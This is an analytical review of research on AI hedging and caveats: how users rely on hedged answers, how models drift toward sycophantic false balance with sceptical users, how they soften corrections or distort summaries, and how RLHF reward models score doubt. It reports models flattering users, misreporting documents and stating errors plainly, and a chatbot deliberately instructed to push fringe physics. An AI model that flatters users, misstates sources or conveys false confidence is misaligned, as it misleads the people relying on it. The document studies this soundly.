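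When a chatbot warns that it may have misremembered the date of a treaty, it is like the scientist who admits a limitation. When it suggests that the theory of tides is incomplete, it is commenting on oceanographers' work from the outside. The news experiments suggest that such a comment might make readers trust the oceanographers less. Readers might also trust the chatbot more for seeming careful, which would make its next speculative caveat more persuasive. Researchers who measured only trust in the chatbot would count that added trust as a success.

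### When an AI hedges its answer

Experiments with AI answers can measure reliance more directly, because people have to decide whether to use the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about the capitals of little-known countries, such as Palau. In the first part, 25 participants saw only the beginning of each answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it gave a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

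Marvin's wording came from models in use in 2023, and regular users have since had years to get used to chatbots' disclaimers. Still, the result suggests that people treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. This is a strong argument for hedging doubtful answers, because leaving out the hedge in effect signals to readers that they don't need to check.

Zhou and colleagues then recruited 25 new people for each of three longer games. Participants saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up themselves. In one game, Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. Participants in that game made the right decision 97% of the time.

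In another game, Marvin hedged on five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision only 66% of the time in those rounds, but 98% of the time later, once the hedges were accurate again. Much of this gap follows from the design, because someone who trusted every hedge would have looked up those five correct answers and scored 75%. Participants scored nine points lower than that. The misplaced hedges may have made them unsure about other answers too, but with so few participants the difference could also be chance.

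People recovered less well from false confidence than from unnecessary hedging. In the game where Marvin was certain about five wrong answers, they scored 76% in the affected rounds and only 86% afterwards. Unnecessary hedging therefore seems the less serious fault, at least when people get immediate feedback. A chatbot user who reads a baseless caveat about the tides rarely gets feedback, so the quick recovery to 98% after unnecessary hedging may not carry over.

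People may also adjust to how often speakers of a language hedge. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar trivia task with bilingual participants in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers use "I think" and "maybe" more routinely, so listeners have good reason to give these hedges less weight. This is some evidence that frequent hedging leads people to ignore hedges, including warranted ones. But the study compares languages, so it doesn't show how quickly an English speaker would learn to discount one chatbot's hedges.

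The grammatical subject of a hedge may matter as well. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate overall. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This may be because an impersonal hedge leaves open whether the AI is unsure or the medical evidence is unclear.

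### Hedges in the right and wrong places

A hedge that makes people more cautious about everything can improve their results if the AI is often wrong. But a hedge helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears mostly on the wrong ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. In the recordings, a person described which piece to place, and the AI model GPT-4.1 chose one from a set of similar-looking pieces. The model was right only about 36% of the time. The 210 participants took the point of view of the person giving instructions and decided whether to accept the model's moves.

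One group saw the model's original messages, which were often vague. Other groups saw messages with an added description of the piece the model had placed, and some of those messages also contained hedges. For one of the groups that saw hedges, the researchers used their knowledge of the answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For another, they asked the model to spread its belief over the available pieces and added a hedge whenever it was spread widely enough.

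| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedging only the wrong moves helped them about as much as letting them see the board, and they accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty sounded just as unsure to participants, but the gap was only 10 points. That was also smaller than the 22-point gap with descriptions and no hedges, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

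The model's uncertainty was a very poor guide to which moves were wrong. About 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, but so were about 64% of all moves, so its hedging was close to reflexive. The hedges also led people to reject more correct moves. People accepted 87% of the correct moves the model had flagged when they saw them without a hedge, but only 49% when they saw them with one.

Poelitz and colleagues therefore show how useful hedges could be and how much that depends on placing them well. No deployed model could copy the successful version, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. Describing the piece is more practical, and it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without affecting acceptance of right ones, because people could compare the description with their request. A grounded caveat similarly gives the reader a specific statement to check.

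Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested something much closer to a speculative caveat on a settled claim. They showed 5,151 US adults who use AI a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The mathematics question asked how fast a 2 kg block accelerates on a frictionless surface under a force of 4 newtons. The correct answer applies Newton's second law:

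$$a = \frac{F}{m} = \frac{4\text{ N}}{2\text{ kg}} = 2\text{ m/s}^2$$

Some participants saw this answer with a warning that "There may be disagreement in the math world" and advice to double-check the approach, although no mathematician or physicist disputes the calculation. Others saw different signs of low confidence, such as a label or a figure of 30%, and others saw signs of high confidence. The answers were wrong in half of the design.

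People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.77 to answers with a sign of high confidence and 3.62 to answers with a sign of low confidence. The effect didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers, so low confidence seems to have made people doubt both about equally. The 0.15-point drop is small, but correct answers scored only about 0.16 points higher than wrong ones. A misplaced sign of doubt could therefore lower a correct answer's rating almost to that of a wrong one.

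These averages combine four kinds of confidence signal and three topics. Only about 85 people saw each exact combination, including the correct Newton answer with its warning about disagreement. An effect of 0.15 points would usually go undetected in a group that small, so the experiment can't show what the warning did by itself. Warren and colleagues found that the signals no longer affected trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. Most readers of an explanation don't learn that unless they look it up.

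Tone can also change how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short scenario, and an AI model's moral judgment of it with the written reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the wording, making it hedged, neutral or confident. People reported an error 50% of the time with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. Their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the model barely changed.

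This could mean that hedges encourage people to check the reasoning. But people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations on average, a higher figure than for any of the three tones. The figures for tone therefore seem to include the sound explanations, where reporting an error is a mistake. Hedged wording may have made people better at finding errors, or only more likely to suspect them. The clearest result is about confident wording, since the hedged and neutral versions differed by only three points. Park and colleagues show that how people judge a text can change without the change appearing in their trust ratings.

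### What readers understand

Tests of comprehension are much rarer than tests of trust. In an early one, *Readers' Learning from Prose* (1988), Crismore and Vande Kopple gave ninth-grade students social studies and science passages with or without hedges and measured how much they learned. Students learned more from some of the hedged versions, depending on details such as where the hedges appeared. The result is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about whether the students understood what was uncertain, or whether hedges in AI-written explanations would have the same effect.

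More recent studies mostly ask readers how well they think they understood. Bott and colleagues' participants rated how comprehensible the news reports were, and the German students did the same for the texts on electromagnetic fields. But a reader can find "The full explanation may be more complex than current theory suggests" easy to understand and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Warren and colleagues asked the more useful question of whether the chatbot gave people enough information to evaluate its accuracy. Signs of low confidence made people more doubtful but made no detectable difference to their answers to this question.

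A direct test would be to ask readers what the caveat applies to. After the tides explanation with the sentence about coastlines, for example, researchers could ask whether the Moon is the main cause of the tides, and whether two beaches an hour apart can have very different high tides. Readers who answer yes to both have understood the caveat. Those who answer no about the Moon have become more cautious about the wrong claim, which a rating of trust or confidence wouldn't reveal.

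## How AI models use caveats in practice

One could measure how often models add speculative caveats to settled claims by asking a model to explain many settled findings and counting the answers that include a baseless doubt. Researchers have mostly measured related things instead, such as how models answer people who are already sceptical, whether they hedge wrong answers more than right ones, and how they treat a study's limitations when summarising it.

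### Settled science and a sceptical user

Language models tend to agree with their users, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. If a user writes "I think this is all overblown", a model might therefore present a settled finding as one side of an open debate. Cheon (2026) tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, using 135,000 single answers from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

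The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some concerned a fact, such as whether human activity is the main driver of warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own opinion, which a good answer would correct. Cheon worded each question in five ways and added a remark from the user that was neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The worried remark served as a control, because a model that reacts to any opinionated user should react to worry as well.

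False balance didn't rise with scepticism, staying near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 3, while agreement with the consensus stayed near the top. Cheon also counted phrases, which can reveal smaller changes. In Llama's climate answers, the rate of phrases asserting the consensus nearly tripled between neutral and strongly sceptical users, from 0.066 to 0.185, while hedging and false balance hardly changed. The rate rose by 0.054 in Qwen, whose tone also softened, and by only 0.002 in Mistral. Worry had almost no effect on any of the models.

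Llama was modestly more assertive when writing for the sceptic. An independent judge comparing pairs of answers to the same question picked the one for the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

Neutral users also got almost no false balance, which is the most relevant result for spontaneous doubt. But a scale from 0 to 3 is too coarse to register half a sentence of doubt. An answer with nine sentences of good evidence and one about what current theory might be missing would probably still score close to zero for false balance.

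When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama asserted the consensus more when it corrected climate myths (+0.133) but less when it corrected vaccine myths (−0.050). Its statements of fact about vaccines became only slightly more assertive. Qwen's statements of fact changed about as much for vaccines as for climate, so not all small models have this weakness.

Assertiveness also changed over longer conversations. Cheon ran climate conversations in which the user grew more sceptical over five turns and ended with a conspiracy theory. Llama's average assertiveness rating barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54. But its rating for statements of fact fell by 0.38, with some statements going from the strongest rating to the weakest. Its rating for corrections of myths rose by 0.50, possibly because a myth gives the model something specific to rebut. Qwen's overall rating fell by 0.22, and Mistral's rose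 by 0.17. Each average covers only a few items, so these results show that a model can state facts less assertively as a conversation goes on, but not how large the drop usually is.

Cheon also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's single answers stayed steady because the model barely registered the scepticism. If so, a model can pass a test of single answers and still change its behaviour in a longer conversation. All three models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and Cheon leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

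### Corrections that sound like doubts

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports tests of seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements built from multiple-choice exam questions. One question is about how often sunspots increase, and a wrong option gives a hundred years instead of about eleven. The simulated users mostly asked for material about the statement, such as search terms or study resources for a student or academic papers for a professor, rather than whether it was true.

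Across five languages, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers to these requests. They typically said outright that the claim was wrong in fewer than half of those answers. In the rest, they used softer wording, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all answers, the models mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%.

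When a claim is known to be false, a soft correction makes the question sound less settled than it is. For example, calling the claim "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" suggests that experts are still changing their minds. The wording may only be polite, but a student who doesn't know the subject could read it as real doubt.

The researchers then showed model answers to 300 people, who rated the accuracy of the false statements before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only outright refutation reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after an indirect correction, compared with 46.7% after an outright one. Among Chinese speakers, ratings changed significantly only when the model first affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly. Even outright refutations left more than half of the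 ratings uncorrected, possibly because the answers averaged about 47 lines, with the correction in two or three of them.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Testing a model only on settled science can't show whether its hedges are informative, because that requires comparing sound and unsound answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one with a key detail missing. For example, one complete question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its incomplete version asked only about "this chief".

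The models hedged wrong answers more often than correct ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Sadi and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well the hedges separated wrong answers from correct ones. AUROC is the probability of identifying the wrong answer in a random pair, one wrong and one correct, by choosing the more hedged answer and tossing a coin if they are equally hedged. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

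If each answer simply counts as hedged or not, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the correct one does in about 8%. The remaining 70% are ties, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}\approx 0.22+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.70=0.57$$

Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 using their own three-level scale of certainty. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These hedges carry about 0.02 bits per answer, by the same measure that gave the invented careful writer 0.44 bits per claim and the reflexive writer 0.03.

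The models don't otherwise resemble the reflexive writer, who hedged too much. On complete questions, they hedged only 8.2% of their correct answers and 22.3% of their wrong ones, so missing hedges were a bigger problem than surplus ones. The instructions asked for concise answers, which leave less room for caveats than full explanations. A hedge on a correct answer can also be honest, as when a model guesses the right tribe.

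The incomplete questions come close to testing grounded caveats, because they gave the models a specific reason for doubt. The models asked for the missing detail 33.7% of the time, which is probably the best response. When they answered anyway, they were wrong more often than on the complete questions (52.0% against 39.1%) but hedged their wrong answers about as often. Only 5.7% of these answers mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it, as in "assuming you mean Geronimo".

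The percentages depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. The two raters agreed only moderately about certainty at first. They then reread the definitions, scored the answers again and agreed completely. A broader definition would raise the rate of hedging on both correct and wrong answers.

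Some models do better when they express doubt explicitly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that keeps what a document says apart from what the model itself recalls. For two models, the researchers grouped the recalled part of the answers by wording:

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: correct | Llama: answers | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
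| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

The wording is in the right order for both models, and an answer with "not sure" in it was usually wrong. The weakness is that Qwen used no such wording in about two thirds of its answers. A system that asks a model to report its own knowledge separately may also get more informative wording than an ordinary chat would. (All of these figures compare hedges with the truth. Comparing them with the model's own confidence is a different test.)

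Models also have trouble choosing the right word even when they have all the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of 100 predicted probabilities for events such as floods. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again. But they often chose phrases out of order, for example using a more confident phrase for a less certain prediction.

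The models did much worse on certainty than on likelihood, and changing the topic could change their choices even though the numbers came from the same distributions. Giving them precomputed key statistics didn't solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, so the results are weaker evidence about the best ones. Still, a model that can't match words to numbers it has been given will probably have more trouble expressing doubts that nobody has quantified.

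### Doubt added to someone else's text

Models can also add doubt when asked to report what a document says. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues prepared 940 pairs of documents, each about a large study that had supposedly confirmed some claim. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim. In one pair, for example, the study had confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun in one document and that the Sun orbits the Earth in the other. Models then had to summarise each document in one sentence. A summary counted as accurate if it kept "confirmed" at full strength, whether or not the claim was true. Common failures included weakening "confirmed" to "claims" or "suggests", adding a correction, refusing, and reporting the opposite of what the document said.

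Most of the added doubt fell on false claims. When asked directly and given a standard instruction to be helpful, each of the 22 models and training versions relayed the true claims accurately at least 94% of the time. Accuracy on the false claims ranged from 65% to 94% across them. These results are much stronger evidence of unreliable summaries than of unfounded doubt. A summary that changes a document's claims badly serves someone who wants to know what the document says, but it is reasonable to doubt that the Sun orbits the Earth.

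The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6. When told to reason before summarising, it accurately relayed only 42.4% of the true claims, down from 99.0%, while every other model stayed above 86%. It mostly recast the documents as fiction, satire or a hypothetical, which casts more doubt on a claim than a hedge does. Zahraei and colleagues think that it treated true claims that seemed counterintuitive the way it treated false ones. The documents may have contributed, because a report that a large study has confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun reads like satire.

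Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With a direct request, the models misreported between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly by hedging. Here too, the doubt was about false claims. The definition of hedging also included phrases like "according to the document", which many editors would want in a summary, so some of the measured doubt may be ordinary attribution.

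Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, show how easily someone can deliberately make a chatbot cast doubt on mainstream physics. They customised ChatGPT using a feature that lets anyone supply documents and instructions. They gave each customised version ten papers from viXra, a repository for work outside the mainstream, and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with other research. Asked whether gravitational waves exist, the customised version described them as real but denied that they are ripples in spacetime. Two experts scored this answer 1 and 0 out of 10, and scored the answer from ordinary ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1) 7 and 9.

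Ordinary ChatGPT also scored between 6 and 10 on all five questions about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. So the experiment shows what a malicious or careless person could build, but gives no evidence that ordinary chatbots raise fringe doubts unprompted.

Collins and colleagues also found a case where most models left out a grounded caveat. They asked several models to write up an imaginary discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun spiralling into a black hole of a thousand solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the responses pointed this out, and none mentioned that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy pair. The request to write up the finding as a journal article may have discouraged objections, but a physicist would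 have raised them anyway.

### Limits that go missing

The best evidence that models drop grounded caveats comes from summaries of research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which came from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: turning a result about some participants into a statement about everyone, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For instance, "60% of the patients in the trial improved" might become "the treatment improves symptoms".

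Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had a broad conclusion of this sort. The table shows how many of the summaries did when the model was asked only for a summary and when it was also asked to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

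Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model in the table except Claude. For full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

A broad conclusion can be true. Plenty of evidence supports "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks", even though it is in the present tense and gives no numbers. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the summaries matched the originals, not whether the broader claims were true, so their figures overstate how often a model left out something important. The results for medical abstracts are still worrying, because four fifths of the abstracts had kept their conclusions narrow and readers may base treatment on the summaries. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before. Summaries by the three versions of Claude didn't differ significantly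 from the originals, so a model can summarise without broadening.

Models may leave out the limits of a finding partly because they associate unqualified wording with strong evidence. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate research findings worded as general truths, as past results or with a hedge, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople rated the general statements as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. Rating a sentence is a different task from writing one, so this result only hints at the cause.

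### Why one answer can have both faults

A model can leave out the caveats that matter and still sound cautious. To write a grounded caveat, it has to retrieve a particular fact, such as who took part in a trial, and treat it as important enough to mention. Such details are easy to cut from a short summary because the sentence reads just as well without them. A stock phrase like "more research may be needed" is easier to produce because it doesn't require any facts about the study.

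Both faults fit in one sentence. Suppose a paper about an imaginary drug contains this result:

> In a trial of 300 adults under 65, those who took the drug recovered one day sooner on average. The trial excluded people with kidney disease.

A model might summarise it as follows:

> The drug speeds up recovery, although more research may be needed to fully understand its effects.

The summary omits the size of the trial, the size of the benefit, the age limit and the exclusion of people with kidney disease. The last two would give a 70-year-old with kidney disease good reason to ask a doctor about this drug. The summary instead adds a doubt that a reader can't act on. Yet a program that counts words like "may" would find one hedge in the summary and none in the original, and rate the summary as more cautious.

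A model could also use about the right number of caveats overall and still make both errors often. If it dropped 60 real limits from 100 summaries and added 60 stock doubts, the total wouldn't change. Researchers would need to measure both the share of real limits the model keeps and the share of settled claims to which it adds a baseless doubt. Training may affect the two rates differently.

None of these studies reports both rates or compares how often a current frontier model adds caveats to settled claims and to open ones. The closest attempt is a set of hedging tests from Google DeepMind, which *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as covering both controversial and settled topics. But the task it spells out looks only for disputed claims that a model states without hedging, such as a single cause for the collapse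 of Bronze Age civilisations. A model that wrote "may" in every sentence would do well on that task, even if it also hedged settled claims, such as what causes the tides.

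## Whether training rewards speculative caveats

In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained with RLHF. One sample question was what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer began by stating that there is "no way to accurately predict what will happen". It then listed unpredictable factors, including the material of the pumpkin, which is usually known. The likely outcomes, that the cannonball would knock the pumpkin down, crack it or obliterate it, appeared only in the last sentence.

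*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of too much hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model said the answer was difficult to know and listed several possibilities. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode, and they suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame for the hedging. OpenAI had told the roughly 40 contractors who ranked the model's answers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. The contractors may have rewarded hedges in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

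This is a reasonable guess, but Ouyang and colleagues had little evidence for it. They chose the question to illustrate the fault and didn't measure how often it occurred. They also didn't check whether the model hedged less before RLHF. The contractors had written example answers for an earlier stage of training, so the hedging could have come from those.

Hedged answers could also have won for a different reason. When GPT-3 got the same question without the extra training, it replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Anyone choosing between that and a hedged answer would pick the hedged one, however much they disliked hedging. After enough choices like this, a reward model could associate hedges with good answers. (Most of the contractors' comparisons were between answers from models that had already had some training, so the bad answers were probably less bizarre.)

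### How reward models score a hedge

Later tests of reward models mostly suggest the opposite. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia games with Marvin, also examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They had it score responses to questions about capital cities, where each response consisted of an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

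The standard way to interpret such scores is to convert the gap between two responses into the probability that a person would prefer the first:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. The gap between plain and hedged openings is 5.89, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7%. So if the scores mean what they are supposed to, almost everybody would choose the plain opening.

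Human raters were far less one-sided. In the preference datasets behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected, so a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time. Some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers, since people and models tend to hedge when unsure. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters weren't simply choosing whichever answer sounded surer.

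The reward model apparently turned a mild dislike among raters into a heavy penalty. The comparison isn't exact, because the datasets cover all sorts of requests and the test covered only capital cities. But it suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate a weak tendency in the data, and the same could happen with a weak preference for caveats.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF, a comparison missing from the InstructGPT work. Among the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they tested, the versions without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that RLHF generally makes models hedge more. However, the models were answering multiple-choice questions, often with an instruction to state how certain they were, so the result may not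 hold for explanations.

More recent reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that led a major benchmark at the time and the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others plain. A good reward model should rank the four possible combinations like this:

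$$\text{plain right} \;\ge\; \text{hedged right} \;\ge\; \text{hedged wrong} \;\ge\; \text{plain wrong}$$

All five reward models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when the order should be the reverse. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer had a hedge. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would teach it to state its mistakes plainly, even though users tend to rely on plain statements about as much as on confident ones.

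The bias extends to confidence ratings. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of good and poor answers from a standard test set and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High ratings ranged from 7 to 10 and low ratings from 0 to 3. The table covers ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model because of how it was trained.

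| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same good answer twice: high rating beats low | 97% | 60% |
| Same poor answer twice: high rating beats low | 87% | 59% |
| No ratings: poor answer beats good | 8% | 25% |
| Poor answer rated high beats good answer rated low | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM could usually tell a good answer from a poor one, but adding a number at the end reversed most of its choices. Leng and colleagues also asked two pairs of chat models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. The versions from before preference training gave a wide range of ratings, while the later versions mostly gave high ones.

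There is fairly strong evidence that this sort of training discourages models from expressing doubt in short answers. DeVilling (2025) argues more generally in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF rewards fluent, confident answers because raters penalise any admission of uncertainty.

The experiments don't fully support that argument. "I'm not entirely sure" and a confidence rating express doubt about the speaker's own answer, while the sentence about current theory in the tides example casts doubt on a whole field and may make the speaker sound better informed. A reward model could penalise the first kind of doubt and reward the second. The tests also used questions with one right answer, and a reader who wants a city's name has little use for anything else. Someone who asks how tides work expects several sentences, and may see one more about the limits of the theory as a sign of thoroughness.

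### Vague answers and hedged answers

Some evidence suggests that reward models favour answers that avoid committing to anything specific. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for five suspected biases, including one towards vagueness. Vague and specific answers from ordinary chats also differ in length, accuracy and much else, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to be vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to be specific again. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that any change in style caused by rewriting affected both versions.

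They then calculated two numbers. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives the vague version the higher score, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most human judges prefer the vague version, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert m_i-h_i\rvert$$

Skew is how often the vague version wins, and miscalibration is how often the reward model's choice differs from the human judges'. A reward model can have the right skew and still be useless. If it and the judges each chose the vague version in 50 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pairs, both skews would be 50% and the miscalibration would be 100%.

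Across four reward models, the vague version scored higher about 61% of the time. Miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with human judges, was above 50%, which is worse than chance. Three general-purpose models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also chose vague answers much more often than people did.

The human judgments in this comparison are weak evidence. The study recruited members of the public for the other four biases, but most of the questions here were about research on language technology, so three of the researchers judged the answers themselves. They knew what the study was about and may have favored specific answers more than most people would. Raters without their expertise might have found the vague versions more impressive.

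"Vague" here means unspecific rather than hedged. In one illustration, an answer says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", which makes four unspecific claims without hedging any of them. A claim can also be hedged but specific, as in "This drug may shorten the illness by a day in adults under 65". The result is therefore evidence that reward models favour broad claims over detailed ones. It doesn't show that they favour "may" or "possibly", and the other experiments suggest they don't.

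Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are hard to prove false. This would also apply to speculative caveats. Nobody can show that the sentence about current theory is wrong, because it doesn't specify any error in the theory. But the researchers' own data give this explanation little support. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, vagueness had much the same relationship to people's choices as it did in the experiment, where people tended to prefer the specific version. As with the hedges on capital cities, the preference for vagueness may have developed mainly in the reward models.

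### When a caveat could pay

One way to reconcile the InstructGPT hypothesis with the later tests is that raters penalise hedges when they can check the answer, and reward them when they can't or when the topic is sensitive. A small model helps to show what this would require. Suppose a rater gives a plain answer 10 points and takes off 8 if they object to it. An answer with a caveat starts at 9, because it is a little less direct, but loses only 2 points if the rater objects, because the caveat has already conceded that it could be wrong. If $d$ is the chance that the rater objects, the average scores are

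$$\text{plain}=10-8d \qquad\qquad \text{with a caveat}=9-2d$$

The caveat pays when $d$ is above one in six. All of the numbers, including the chances in this table, are invented:

| Question and answer | Chance of an objection | Plain | With a caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Mauritania, right, rater looks it up | 0% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Cause of the tides, right, rater doesn't know | 5% | 9.6 | 8.9 |
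| Vaccines and autism, right, some raters disagree | 30% | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Capital of Mauritania, wrong, rater looks it up | 100% | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The vaccine row is the troubling one because the claim is settled and the plain answer is correct, yet a model would get more reward for adding doubt. The added doubt placates the raters who disagree.

The tides row shows that part of the reconciliation doesn't work as stated. A rater who can't check an answer can't find its mistakes either, so the model gains little by admitting it might be wrong. There has to be another incentive for the caveat. An instruction to reward humility could provide one, since a rater who can't judge the content may judge the tone instead. If the instruction adds one point for sounding humble, the caveated answer on tides rises to 9.9 and beats the plain one.

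The account has two bigger problems. First, it predicts in the last row that hedging a wrong answer should be highly rewarded, but Fein and colleagues found the opposite in reward models. A defender could reply that a reward model can't look anything up and often can't detect a wrong answer, so it rarely penalizes the error. That may be true, but then the account describes careful human raters better than the reward models used to train chatbots.

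The pumpkin question is another problem for this account. Few people find the topic sensitive, and most raters could easily picture the result, so InstructGPT should have answered plainly. The example fits only if a habit of adding caveats that was rewarded on difficult questions spread to easy ones. That is possible, because a reward model learns general patterns from a limited number of comparisons, but it makes the account harder to test, since almost any misplaced caveat could be explained that way.

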